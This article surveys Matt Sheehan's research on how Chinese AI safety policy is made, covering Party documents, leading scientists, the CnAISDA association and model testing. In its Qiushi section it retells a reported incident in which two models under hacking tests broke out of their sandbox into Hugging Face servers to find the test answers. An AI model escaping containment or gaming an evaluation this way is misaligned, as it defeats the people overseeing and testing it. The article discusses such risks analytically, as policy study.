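# Matt Sheehan on China's AI safety institutions and the people behind them

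## Who Matt Sheehan is and how he reads Chinese AI policy

Matt Sheehan is an American researcher who studies how China makes policy on artificial intelligence. He is a senior fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington, and co-directs its U.S.-China AI Initiative. Part of his work is about the Chinese scientists, advisers and institutions that take severe risks from advanced AI seriously, and what their concern might allow China and the United States to do together.

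These dangers are usually called frontier risk, meaning the chance of severe, large-scale harm from the most advanced AI systems. Someone could misuse a model, for instance to help build a biological weapon, or humans could lose control of a system that evaded its operators and gathered resources on its own. In 2023 Britain and the United States each founded an AI safety institute (AISI), a government-backed body that works to reduce AI risks. These first two institutes do this by testing advanced models. China launched its counterpart, the China AI Safety and Development Association, in February 2025.

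### Career and sources

Sheehan came to the subject through journalism. He knew almost nothing about China until he took a summer job in Beijing halfway through college, he told host Grace Shao in Differentiated Understanding's podcast interview *Matt Sheehan on China's AI Policies* (2026). After graduating, he moved to Xi'an, taught English and worked his way into reporting. He lived in China from 2010 to 2016 and was the World Post's first China correspondent, according to his Carnegie Endowment staff biography, *Matt Sheehan*. Back in the United States, he led research on Chinese technology at MacroPolo, the Paulson Institute's think tank, and wrote *The Transpacific Experiment* (2019), a book on California's ties with China.

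He has worked almost entirely on Chinese AI since 2017. For the first few years he compared Chinese and American capabilities. In 2021, when Beijing began issuing binding rules on algorithms, he switched to regulation. He told Shao he was betting that if China stayed at or near the frontier, its domestic rules would have large effects abroad.

For much of that time he saw little sign that frontier risk was getting attention in China. When Colville (2024) asked him in *How China Thinks About AI Safety* how Chinese elites discussed the subject, Sheehan said that two years earlier he would have called it something people sometimes raised in private. It was absent from mainstream policy debate then, and even scientists rarely discussed it. His assessment changed over 2023 and 2024, as prominent Chinese computer scientists began to speak publicly about catastrophic risk.

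Sheehan works from Chinese-language documents and conversations with the people who help write them. He also runs informal exercises in which American and Chinese policy experts rank AI risks and then discuss the results. In one exercise in early 2024, the Chinese participants ranked the effect on jobs sixth out of seven. About a year later, some of them told him that thinking in China had changed a great deal. These exercises reach a few dozen people at most, all willing to talk to an American think tank, so they are better for detecting a shift in expert opinion than for measuring how far it has spread. He uses machine translation for first drafts, but he told Shao that it obscures how a phrase's meaning changes with context, and much of his analysis depends on those changes.

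### How an idea becomes a rule

Sheehan calls his method reverse engineering. In *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (2023), he breaks a finished regulation into its terms, concepts and requirements, and traces each one back to where it first appeared. For example, he traced the phrase "algorithmic recommendation" to a 2017 campaign in Party media against Toutiao, a news app whose software chose what each reader saw, leaving the Party with no editor to hold responsible.

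From this work he built a model that he calls the policy funnel. It has four layers:

- real-world events, which create the need for a policy and limit the options
- the worldview of Xi Jinping and the ideology of the Chinese Communist Party, which settle what counts as a problem
- the "world of ideas", where scholars, scientists, journalists and corporate lobbyists argue over solutions
- the Party and government bureaucracies, which draft the rule

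Proposals do not fall neatly from top to bottom; they bounce between the layers, often more than once.

In Sheehan's account, Xi sets the general direction of AI policy and acts as a backstop. No official will contradict his expressed wishes, but other people still decide a great deal. Many foreign observers assume instead that Xi decides everything. He does intervene in some matters, and Sheehan cites his decision to cancel the stock market listing of the finance company Ant Group. State media often describe Xi as directing policy in other areas, but they did not do so for the early AI rules, which also lack the hard-line character of his interventions.

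The best-documented case is an odd clause on labour rights in the 2021 regulation on recommendation algorithms. In *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, Sheehan (2024) traced it to sociologists who had spent years surveying food-delivery couriers. In September 2020 the magazine *Renwu* drew on their research for an exposé of how delivery apps set times so short that riders ran red lights, and some were killed. The article went viral, and state media also criticised the apps. In July 2021 seven agencies told the platforms to stop using "the strictest algorithm", and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, wrote protections for workers into its own regulation. Advisers who had taken part in the drafting told Sheehan that the article had prompted these protections. The couriers themselves had no such access to policymakers, and police often detained the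 leaders of their strikes.

Ideas also have to reach the top leadership from below. Between 2017 and 2020 the CAC made itself the main regulator for both recommendation algorithms and deepfakes, and in December 2020 the Party's Central Committee put the two on its list of legal problems to solve by 2025. Sheehan counts this as a success for the agency's "policy entrepreneurship", in which someone outside the top leadership works to get an idea onto the government's agenda. With that mandate, the CAC went back to academics, think tanks and companies for the details, because it knows a lot about controlling online content but much less about the technical and legal side of AI. A single regulation may involve more than a hundred outside experts, and regulators sometimes ask one of them to draft a passage.

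Academics have an advantage here. Sheehan (2024) observed in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly* that technology executives often dominate American debates on AI, whereas Chinese business leaders are neither as eager nor as able to shape public debate. Academics tend to fill the government's advisory bodies, and officials consult them as policy develops. Companies still have influence but exercise it more quietly. In May 2020 the research institute of the technology company Tencent published a report proposing "deep synthesis" as a neutral replacement for "deepfake". The term had never appeared in Chinese state media before, but in January 2022 the CAC put it in the title of a draft regulation. Sheehan could not establish how it got there. He suspects that the move partly backfired, because the regulators also adopted Tencent's much broader definition, so the regulation covered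 far more than face-swapping.

The model may not fully apply to frontier risk. Couriers were already dying when *Renwu* published its article, and face-swapped videos had spread across the Chinese internet. Warnings about future systems have no comparable public outcry behind them, so they depend much more on the standing of the people who give them. The top leadership has also become more involved since the period Sheehan studied for the funnel. He told Colville that from 2023 the Politburo and the Central Committee wanted more direct involvement in AI governance, which they had come to see as a question of national power.

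China's AI policy also cycles between control and growth as the country's view of its own technological and economic position changes, according to *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025). Sheehan told Shao that China pushed for growth from 2017 to 2020, that the CAC led a crackdown over the next three years, and that policy has been rebalancing since 2023. He believes the leadership chose the National Development and Reform Commission, a powerful economic planning body, to coordinate the ministries. He bases this partly on what people told him, and he admits that the details of how it works are secret.

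### Two problems of language

The word *anquan* in these documents means both "safety" and "security". Chinese speakers use it for cybersecurity (*wangluo anquan*, "network security"), for keeping politically sensitive material offline, and for preventing a catastrophe caused by AI. Sheehan notes that when the CAC's early regulations required companies to evaluate their algorithms for *anquan*, the purpose was to stop the spread of content that was politically sensitive or infringed on citizens' economic and social rights. Official translators switch between the two English words without much logic, so the English text is a poor guide to which meaning is intended.

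Sheehan told Shao that it is "very naive" to take every "safety" in a translated document as a sign of concern about powerful AI. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology has translated many of China's safety and security standards for generative AI. Its overview, *Translation Snapshot Chinese Generative AI Safety Standards* (2025), supports him, concluding that the standards as a whole reflect leaders' worries about output that the Party finds objectionable. But it has become harder to assume that *anquan* always means censorship. Sheehan told Colville in September 2024 that over the previous year the Party had begun to use "AI safety" in a way closer to the Western sense. He decides which sense applies by looking at the neighbouring clauses. When *anquan* appears in a list with biosecurity and disaster relief, it probably does not refer to the political content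 of chatbots' answers.

"Controllable" is just as ambiguous. In *Xi Jinping's Big AI Speech, Annotated*, Sheehan (2026) distinguishes three uses. In the 2010s, officials used it rather vaguely to mean that the Chinese state should have sovereign control over the technology, from the hardware up. From the early 2020s, some documents referred explicitly to human control over AI. More recently, the word has also appeared in industrial contexts, where "loss of control" can mean that an AI-powered industrial system has malfunctioned. The phrase "ensure that AI is always under human control", which Sheehan believes first appeared in a set of ethical norms in 2021, is much less ambiguous, and he is willing to read it as referring to frontier risks. He is more cautious about "loss of control" on its own, even when Xi is the speaker.

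### A worked example: "emergency response"

In February 2025 a new national emergency plan listed AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. In April Xi called for China to set up systems for technical monitoring, early risk warning and emergency response in AI. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2025) concludes that the Chinese authorities are seriously considering catastrophic risks from AI, which the paper defines as events with at least dozens of casualties or billions of dollars in damage.

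That September TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, issued the country's first emergency response guide for generative AI. Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, described it in its newsletter, AI Safety in China. The guide sorts incidents into three broad types, which are harmful or illegal content, leaks and corruption of data, and cyberattacks, including tampering with a model. It also sets four levels of severity. Its example of the highest level is large-scale AI misinformation that threatens national security, and its example of the second is a mass leak of sensitive personal data. The guide refers briefly to AI-driven cyberattacks and does not cover loss of control. The consultancy Trivium China called it a content control standard in the headline of its analysis, *TC260 releases genAI content control standard* (2025).

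Sheehan uses the guide to warn readers who care about AI safety against reading too much into the phrase "emergency response." Officials have used it regularly for a year or two, but outsiders don't yet know what systems will result, and the first technical document under that name dealt mainly with content risks.

Zhang and colleagues do not really dispute this description, and they grant that China's current measures are aimed primarily at content and security harms. But Chinese emergency law divides the work into prevention, monitoring, response and recovery, and they argue that regulators could add tests for dangerous capabilities to the first two phases. Concordia AI likewise expects the reporting channels and response teams to be useful for frontier risks later on. The term's meaning may already be widening. A later issue of AI Safety in China covers a report from the World Internet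 Conference, which has close ties to the CAC. The report proposes international emergency protocols for suspending risky experiments and halting model deployment. Sheehan's reading is still safer for now, because these protocols are only a proposal, while companies already have the guide.

### What counts as evidence

Sheehan gives a document more weight the higher its source. The 2021 ethical norms endorsed human control of AI, but they were soft law from an expert committee under a single ministry, and Sheehan did not take them as the view of the Party leadership. He gave far more weight to a July 2024 decision by the Party's top leaders that called for AI safety oversight, although he could not tell exactly which risks they had in mind.

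He also looks for other explanations for China's gestures on AI safety. China signed the Bletchley Declaration on frontier AI at a British summit in 2023, but the declaration placed no new requirements on anyone, and Chinese officials had long feared exclusion from international rule-making. They had reason to sign whether or not they shared the declaration's concern about frontier AI.

Sheehan looks above all for action. He described a rough progression to Shao, in which people first talk about a risk, then it appears in government documents, and then the state writes binding rules or companies run serious tests. In April 2026 he saw a large increase in talk and some movement into significant documents, but no binding rules requiring safeguards against frontier risks. He had little view of what companies did internally, but he was fairly confident that it fell well short of the testing at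 OpenAI and Anthropic. This didn't surprise him, because China saw itself as behind, and a government trying to catch up expects others to face the dangers first.

Sheehan still thinks the wording of leaders' speeches matters, because an official in a regulatory fight or a scientist applying for a major grant does better with a phrase of Xi's to cite. Even a vague line can therefore move money and staff towards a problem. He told Colville that "we don't really know" what the leaders themselves understand about AI. He infers what he can from the scientists they listen to, but calls that evidence circumstantial.

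## How scientists' warnings reached the Party leadership

Gao Wen is the scientist with the clearest known route to China's leaders. He directs a major AI laboratory, is a dean at Peking University and sits on several high-level government advisory bodies. In 2018 he led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the Party's two dozen or so top leaders. When Sheehan spoke to Colville in September 2024, it was the only full session the Politburo had held on AI.

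In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing*, Sheehan (2024) treats a paper that Gao co-wrote in 2021 as an early sign of Chinese concern about frontier risk. The paper dealt with artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually taken to mean AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Gao and his co-authors argued that an AGI might redesign itself repeatedly, using the abilities it gained each time, and end up far beyond human understanding in an "intelligence explosion". Without sufficient countermeasures, they wrote, the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic". Researchers abroad had argued over this idea for years, but Sheehan found the paper notable because of who was now making the argument.

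In September 2021 an expert committee at the Ministry of Science and Technology issued six ethical norms for AI, one of which was to keep it "always under human control". Xue Lan, a dean at Tsinghua University and one of China's most influential scholars of technology policy, chaired the committee. Sheehan calls this norm the first hint that worries about frontier AI were entering policy discussion, though he doesn't say that Gao's paper led directly to it. He told Colville that no other part of the government referred to safety in this sense until ChatGPT appeared.

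### Yao, Zhang and the joint statements

ChatGPT's release in late 2022 made AI safety a much more prominent subject. In June 2023 the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a state-sponsored laboratory, held a full day of talks on frontier safety between leading Chinese computer scientists and Western colleagues. Several senior Chinese figures spoke publicly about the risks in those months, and Sheehan thinks Andrew Yao was the most important of them.

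Yao was born in China and spent thirty years at American universities, where his work won him the Turing Award, computer science's highest honour. He returned in 2004 to become a dean at Tsinghua and set up the "Yao Class", a very selective programme whose graduates have founded leading AI start-ups. Xi sent him a personal letter to mark his twenty years of work in China. Yao began mentioning AI safety in talks around 2020, and raised it more often and more urgently from 2023.

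In October 2023 he co-wrote "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress" with fellow Turing laureates Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They warned that unchecked development could end in mass death and "the marginalization or extinction of humanity", and asked the big technology companies to spend a third of their AI research budgets on safety. Xue was also a co-author, which makes it easier to believe that his committee had meant human control literally, although he signed the paper two years after the norms came out.

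The same month, Yao helped start the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings at which senior Chinese and Western scientists agree on joint statements. His co-founders were Bengio, Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, and Zhang Ya-Qin. Zhang is a former president of the search company Baidu and founded Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR). Yao and Zhang also served as senior advisers to the first international scientific report on the safety of advanced AI, which Bengio led.

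The second IDAIS meeting, in Beijing in March 2024, produced a list of red lines that developers of frontier AI should not cross. Zhang Peng, chief executive of the model developer Zhipu AI, was one of the signatories. At a summit in Seoul that May, developers promised safeguards on their large models under the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and Zhipu was the first Chinese company to join. Further IDAIS meetings followed in Venice and Shanghai.

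The fifth, held in London in April 2026, addressed a more immediate threat. According to Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), the participants warned that groups with little technical skill and no state backing might master some state-grade cyberattack methods within a year. They urged countries to cooperate against AI-driven hacking and biological misuse.

### Human control becomes Xi's language

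Also in October 2023, Xi introduced the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short statement of China's principles for international rules on AI. It called for ensuring that AI "always remains under human control". Xue's committee had used almost the same words two years earlier, and Sheehan thinks the top leadership had now endorsed them. The similar wording is the best evidence in his account that an idea moved from experts to Xi, but he can't show who passed the idea on or what Xi understood by it.

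A few weeks later China sent Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology and former AI researcher, to the British summit at Bletchley Park. China and twenty-eight other parties signed the declaration on frontier AI risks there.

### The scientists disagree about urgency

The World AI Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai in July 2024 gave these concerns their largest platform so far. Gao described AGI as a distant possibility, while Yao and Zhou Bowen argued that AI research urgently needed to rebalance towards safety. Zhou was making his public debut as director and chief scientist of the state-affiliated Shanghai AI Laboratory.

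Gao's position is compatible with his 2021 paper, since someone can expect a catastrophe by default and still think it is a long way off. But how far off it is matters to an official deciding what to fund. A distant danger justifies some research, while Yao and Zhou wanted researchers to change their priorities now.

Zhou's laboratory was already one of China's most prolific publishers of technical safety research. At the conference it released a report, written with influential policy advisers, proposing that governments fund risk-assessment tools and other results of safety research as public goods and share them through international networks. University groups were also publishing on frontier safety, often building on Western work, but China's leading AI companies published relatively little.

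### One clause in the Third Plenum decision

A few weeks after the conference, the Party's Central Committee issued the decision of its Third Plenum, a meeting held about every five years to set out a blueprint for economic and social policy. The official English text has a clause on instituting "oversight systems to ensure the safety of artificial intelligence". Sheehan translates this more literally as "Establish an AI safety supervision and regulation system". He told Colville that no earlier document of this rank had referred to AI safety as a matter of public safety rather than of content.

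The clause does not define "safety", so Sheehan inferred what he could from its position. It is in the national security section, in a part on "public security governance" that covers emergency response and disaster relief. It follows items on food and drug safety, early warning of biological dangers and, briefly, cybersecurity. The decision addresses AI-generated content elsewhere, so Sheehan says "with confidence" that the drafters did not mean chatbot output here. He thinks they meant large-scale threats to the public, comparable to natural disasters, industrial accidents or epidemics.

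His argument is stronger on what the clause excludes than on what it includes. An AI-assisted biological attack would fit among those neighbouring items, but so would a failure of software that runs a chemical plant, and neither requires a system to escape human control.

One follow-up document, an official explainer, mentioned AI's risks to jobs, privacy and the "norms of international relations", but not frontier risks. Another, an opinion article in *People's Daily*, the newspaper of the Central Committee, came much closer to Western concerns, discussing the dangers of large models and recommending research into "frontier safety technology". Sheehan concluded that the leadership planned to act on AI as a public safety problem, but he could not tell which risks it had in mind or what kind of oversight it wanted. He suggested watching whether China created or strengthened institutions for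 frontier safety.

### On the agenda but undecided

In September 2025 two organisations under the CAC published the AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, a plan for how China should think about AI risks and set technical standards for them. The first version, published a year earlier, had been very general. The second gave more space to misuse, loss of control and the effect of AI on jobs. When Sheehan asked some of the people involved what the changes meant, they told him that safety was on the agenda and they were thinking about it, but had not yet formed a view.

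In May 2026, Sheehan still held that view of the government as a whole when he discussed it with Julian Gewirtz, a former China director on the US National Security Council, in ChinaTalk's *Xi-Trump to talk AI Safety, Huh?* By then, Zhou headed a new technical standards group on AI safety. The largest change was Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model, which Sheehan compared to a bomb that "scrambles this equation". The model's hacking ability had alarmed officials in Washington.

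He did not know how the Party had taken the news, and his contacts with different parts of the bureaucracy gave him conflicting reports. Some officials apparently played it down as another cyber problem of the kind they had handled for years. Others seemed "pretty shook" and wanted to talk. Both reports could be accurate, since ministries with different jobs may react differently.

Sheehan said that people in China had long been more sceptical than Americans about terrorists using AI to make biological or chemical weapons. His explanation, which he called a "half-baked take", was that China doesn't feel besieged by foreign terrorists as the United States does. Gewirtz disagreed. He thought the Party sees enemies everywhere and plans obsessively for the worst case, so its relative calm must come from its assumptions about what AI can do, which may be changing. Sheehan replied that the enemy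 the Party has in mind is usually the American state. A few more demonstrations like Mythos could change official opinion quickly if Gewirtz is right, but would mostly add to fear of the United States if Sheehan is.

### Xi's speech in Shanghai

Xi attended WAIC in person for the first time in July 2026 and gave a keynote. Sheehan considers the speech Xi's most detailed discussion of AI. Much of it was a pitch to developing countries and foreign business, with offers of training and support for open-source models. Xi also repeated the sentence about keeping AI under human control and called for systems to monitor the technology and respond to emergencies.

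The ending of Xi's speech surprised Sheehan more. Xi quoted an old saying that "a man of wisdom adapts to changes", then spoke of AI's "staggering speed" and the need to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Sheehan took the saying as a hint that the speech described the current plan, which would change if the technology did, though he said he might be over-reading it. He repeated his usual caution that "loss of control" can refer to industrial systems, but still found it a striking way to end a speech to that audience. Chinese work on testing for and preventing loss of control was at an early stage, as he understood it, and he thought Xi's words could give it a big boost.

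Party commentators did not all interpret Xi's message the same way. Two days after the speech, the website of *Qiushi*, the Party's main ideological journal, published *让人工智能这匹千里马既跑得快又跑得稳* (2026), a commentary on Xi's image of AI as a fine horse that must run both fast and steadily. The commentary lists biased algorithms, filter bubbles and misuse of data as risks, but not human loss of control.

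Five days later the same website carried a piece entirely about it, Zhong Yan's (钟言, 2026) *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？* (roughly, "Who Takes the Blame If AI Gets Out of Control?"). The article retells an incident OpenAI had just disclosed. The company had been testing the hacking skills of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger unreleased one, with some safety limits lowered and no direct internet access. The models broke out of the test environment and into the servers of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face to look for material from the test. Zhong compares them to an exam candidate who climbs out of the room and searches the teacher's desk for the answers. The article gives Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20 per cent chance that humans will completely lose control, and the computer scientist Yann LeCun's view that such fears project human behaviour onto machines. Zhong sides with those who call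 the risk real, then blames the incident on America's market-driven approach to AI.

### The *Qiushi* article of November 2026

The strongest wording so far appeared in the printed journal on 16 November. Qing Yuan (青原, 2026), in *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to Meet the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance"), wrote that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals that differ from what humans expect and might even threaten human survival.

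There is little ambiguity in the vocabulary here, since a threat to human survival can't be mistaken for a censorship problem or a factory fault. The one doubtful term is *zhineng baofa*, the phrase for "intelligence explosion". jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that some Chinese readers take it more loosely as an "intelligence burst". On that reading, Qing may mean only very fast progress, and not the cycle of self-improvement in Gao's paper, but the warning about goals and survival is the same.

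Sheehan calls this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet, according to jacquesthibs, who adds that some may read the article as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy, and that the article doesn't call for slowing down.

Sheehan habitually reads the text around a passage, and here that text also gives some reason for caution. The warning is one sentence in a long article about international rules. It ends a list that includes deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons, and Qing uses the whole list to argue that no country can manage these risks alone. Qing later criticises unnamed countries for export controls and exclusive clubs, and praises the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China had just set up in Shanghai. The article came out three days before Xi met Donald Trump in Shenzhen.

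People's Daily (2026) had published a similar warning before Qing's, in an interview early in the year with Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Zeng said that today's method of training models on human feedback would probably fail on a superintelligent system, and that it was better to slow down slightly and lay solid safety foundations than to rush. China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) carried an English version under the headline "Better slow than sorry". This was one scientist's opinion, but editors at the Party's own newspaper chose to publish it.

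Party journals also publish the opposite view. In June, *Red Flag Manuscripts*, another Party journal, printed an essay by Yang Jianlei, available on *Qiushi*'s website as part of *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (2026). Yang describes panic about machines replacing humans as a fog that could lead to strategic misjudgement, and insists that AI is a tool without a will of its own. So the Party press had not settled on a line by mid-2026, which fits what officials had told Sheehan.

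### Is the concern sincere?

Sceptics think China talks about AI safety for diplomatic reasons, and Gewirtz's experience gives them some support. When the Biden administration first tried to put AI safety on the agenda for Xi's meeting with the president, Beijing gave it "the cold shoulder". Chinese officials agreed after they noticed that the world expected both powers to lead and that they would give up little by agreeing to talk.

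Sheehan accepts much of this, and he had read the Bletchley signature partly as a way for Beijing to keep its place in international discussions. But diplomacy does not explain the Third Plenum decision well, because that decision sets priorities for China's own officials. Sheehan also told ChinaTalk that the domestic debate had moved largely in response to the technology, and partly because groups inside China had pushed the issue. His impression of the May 2026 summit was that the Americans were the ones pressing to discuss AI safety. That is evidence against the idea that Beijing raises the subject to win favour, though it hardly suggests that the leadership is alarmed.

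Chinese leaders may also sincerely worry that AI threatens the Party. The News International's *China’s spy chief reveals growing fears over AI’s impact on communist party* (September 2026) reported a warning from Chen Yixin, the head of China's top intelligence agency, that AI could be an immediate danger to the Party's hold on power. An official with that fear would want AI under firm control whether or not he believed it could escape human control. Sheehan therefore keeps asking whose control a document refers to. The 2021 formula and Qing's sentence specify human control, but many other passages do not.

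The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that wants an international halt to the race towards superintelligence, is more hopeful that Chinese statements show Beijing might accept limits. Sheehan agrees that the statements matter. Any cooperation requires both countries to recognise a common threat, and in 2024 he thought they were closer to doing so than a year earlier. But he found China's leaders at least as worried about falling further behind the United States. Their advisers often quote a Party saying that "failing to develop is the greatest threat to security". He thought then that binding agreements on frontier AI were unlikely, and in May 2026 he still had "very low expectations" of a grand bargain in which each side holds back if the other does.

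## The China AI Safety and Development Association and the testing of Chinese models

In August 2024, amid rumours that China might create an AI safety institute, Sheehan wrote that decisions about its mission, leadership and bureaucratic powers would help reveal the government's priorities. He saw significant hurdles to creating one, because several parts of the state were competing to lead on AI governance. The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) appeared six months later. On Sheehan's three measures, it has a mainly diplomatic mission, prominent leaders who take frontier risk seriously, and almost no visible power over Chinese developers. Testing of Chinese models happens elsewhere, in state-backed laboratories and under a standards system that has only begun to cover frontier risk.

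### From rival bids to a launch in Paris

The fullest account of the association is *How Some of China’s Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety*, by Sheehan's Carnegie colleague Scott Singer with Elmgren and Guest (2025). They drew on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and Party documents. According to them, the founding of the British and American institutes in late 2023 made some leading Chinese experts want a counterpart. The idea came up in public in June 2024 at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence's conference, where several Chinese panellists responded warmly to comments by the US-based AI researcher Max Tegmark. The Third Plenum's clause on AI safety came a month later, and some people took it as a sign that the top leadership might agree.

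Several groups then seemed to be competing for the role. New institutes opened in Beijing and Shanghai, and websites appeared that purported to represent a Chinese AISI. Zeng Yi, the Chinese Academy of Sciences researcher who later argued in *People's Daily* for slowing down slightly, was especially active. He announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June 2024, and in September he gave a speech at the United Nations with a slide about a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". He also directs the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which works like a safety institute for the city.

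In November 2024 the United States convened an international network of safety institutes in San Francisco. The network had ten founding members and did not include China, though individual Chinese experts joined some of the meetings. DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) lists the explanations for China's absence that observers discussed in private. Bureaucratic friction might have delayed a Chinese institute, the organisers might have wanted only like-minded partners, or Chinese officials might have feared that they would announce an institute and then not be invited.

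CnAISDA made its debut in February 2025 at a side event of the Paris AI Action Summit. Its Chinese name means exactly what Zeng's slide said, but his Beijing institute was not among the eight founding members. They are:

- Tsinghua University and Peking University
- the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- the Chinese Academy of Sciences' Institute of Automation, where Zeng is a professor
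- two research bodies under the industry ministry, the China Center for Information Industry Development and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT)

Singer and colleagues were surprised to find the Center for Information Industry Development in the group, since it has done little international work on AI policy. They suggest it may handle administration, as it does for several industry associations, or represent industrial development among the group's many safety experts.

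### A mission aimed abroad

Singer and colleagues conclude that CnAISDA's main function is to represent China in international discussions of AI. When they wrote, its website was only in English. The British and American institutes test models for dangerous biological and hacking skills, but CnAISDA showed few signs of taking on similar work in China. It gives Chinese experts a way to discuss frontier AI outside the United Nations, the forum Beijing usually prefers.

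The association resembles the first institutes more in its subject than in its function. By early 2025 many newer institutes had turned to more immediate harms, and neither France nor India mentioned loss of control when announcing theirs. CnAISDA's founders, however, raised extreme risks. In a document they presented in Paris, they proposed agreeing in advance on when an AI system's potential to cause catastrophe or threaten human existence should trigger an alarm. They also said the world should be able to stop dangerous models from spreading.

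The association's name puts "safety" before "development" in English but after it in Chinese. Singer and colleagues think this may be a way to stress safety to foreigners while keeping development first at home.

### Leaders with standing

Fu Ying, a former vice minister of foreign affairs, has been the association's main public voice. She leads Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, which has long held talks with American think tanks on AI and national security. In 2019 she led work on a set of principles calling for AI to be safe and controllable. She presented CnAISDA as China's equivalent of an AISI in Paris and in an article for the *South China Morning Post*, although the association's website did not mention her.

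In the article she urged the major AI powers to set aside room for work on catastrophic risks. She also defended open-source models against Yoshua Bengio's warnings. She conceded that they may be easier to misuse but argued that their transparency helps people find problems. This is a real safety argument, and it also suits China, where many leading developers release their models openly.

Tsinghua is the centre of the network. The association's listed address and telephone number are there, and so are Andrew Yao, Xue Lan and Fu. *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a later AI Frontiers article by the Carnegie paper's authors, also names Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory, Wei Kai of CAICT, Xu Wei of Tsinghua and Zeng among the association's leaders. Zeng signed the 2023 statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and he has briefed the UN Security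 Council on the subject.

Zhang Ya-Qin, who co-founded the IDAIS meetings with Yao, is not on that list. He may still have a role, because the website named ten "experts" at launch without explaining their roles. DigiChina also found no announced director.

### Little visible power

Fu wrote that CnAISDA was "established with government support", and an official from the National Development and Reform Commission, the economic planning body, has since confirmed this publicly. CnAISDA's exact place in the bureaucracy is still unclear. Singer and colleagues thought the commission might be the department behind it, though the internet regulator (CAC) and the science and industry ministries also shape AI rules.

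The British institute began with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. In June 2025, CnAISDA had no apparent staff, research teams or budget of its own, and AI Frontiers described much the same situation later that year.

Singer and colleagues think the design makes political sense because a coalition lets the government avoid choosing among competing institutions. An attendee at the Paris launch was harsher in Geopolitechs' *Notes from the Paris AI Action Summit*, calling CnAISDA a loose network rather than a concrete organisation and suggesting that Beijing had not fully decided on its approach or preferred to leave things as they were. Both views are consistent with the indecision that Sheehan's contacts described to him later in 2025.

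Sheehan has written very little about the association. In July 2025 Singer and Sheehan listed its launch as a key event and gave it two sentences, writing that it "credibly claims strong support" from the government. Neither their analysis of Chinese AI risks that October nor his July 2026 proposal for the United States and China mentions it. In 2024 he had said that a Chinese body with a role like the British and American institutes' would be an especially strong signal of official concern. CnAISDA does not test models as those institutes do, so its launch is a weaker signal.

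### What the association has done since

CnAISDA has mostly held meetings. In July 2025 it hosted WAIC's first plenary on AI safety, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*, and the head of a major state-affiliated think tank warned there about AI's misuse for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons.

Its best-documented activity of 2026 is a closed-door evening discussion of frontier AI and critical infrastructure, held on 18 July at the next WAIC. Xue's institute at Tsinghua, I-AIIG, published an account, *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026). More than 70 people attended, including members of delegations from the United States, Britain, Singapore and India. Yao named three categories of risk (misuse, loss of control over long tasks, and "cognitive erosion") and described his team's progress in automating tests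 of frontier models. Topics in the open discussion included what role AI safety institutions should play, which the association had still not settled for itself.

CnAISDA does not always represent China abroad, either. I-AIIG (2026) described the Chinese presence at the February 2026 AI Impact Summit in India and mentioned a vice minister, diplomats and its own researchers, but not CnAISDA.

Paul Triolo, an analyst who attended WAIC in 2025 and 2026, thinks foreigners may have been wrong to look for a single Chinese institute. In Graylin, Triolo and colleagues' *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), he describes a network whose members specialise. Shanghai builds much of the testing infrastructure, while Tsinghua and Zeng's institute work out which risks to test for. This is a fair correction to anyone who judges China only by CnAISDA's budget. But somebody still needs the authority to examine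 a company's model before release, and Triolo acknowledges that China has not yet turned these strengths into a trusted, independent national evaluator.

### Who tests Chinese models

Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, describes the registration and testing already mandatory for Chinese developers, a system that regulators first built to protect the state's control of information. The CAC registered 238 generative AI services in 2024, up from 64 the year before, and its teams audited how models answered politically sensitive questions. These audits reveal little about whether a model could help someone design a pathogen, so CnAISDA's members do most of the testing for that risk.

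The Shanghai AI Laboratory has gone furthest. In July 2025 it and Concordia AI published a framework for managing frontier risks, together with test results for Chinese and foreign models. Chinese researchers had previously done little work on dangers such as strategic deception and the spread of CBRN weapons. The laboratory used Inspect, the British institute's testing software. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the laboratory's methods and choice of risks had moved closer to British and American practice.

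The laboratory also trains large models itself, so its engineers understand their internal workings in ways that outside testers often don't. This puts it in an awkward position, because it may evaluate its competitors. Triolo found little public evidence that the laboratory could legally demand early access to models from companies such as Alibaba or DeepSeek, or that its findings automatically affected regulators' decisions.

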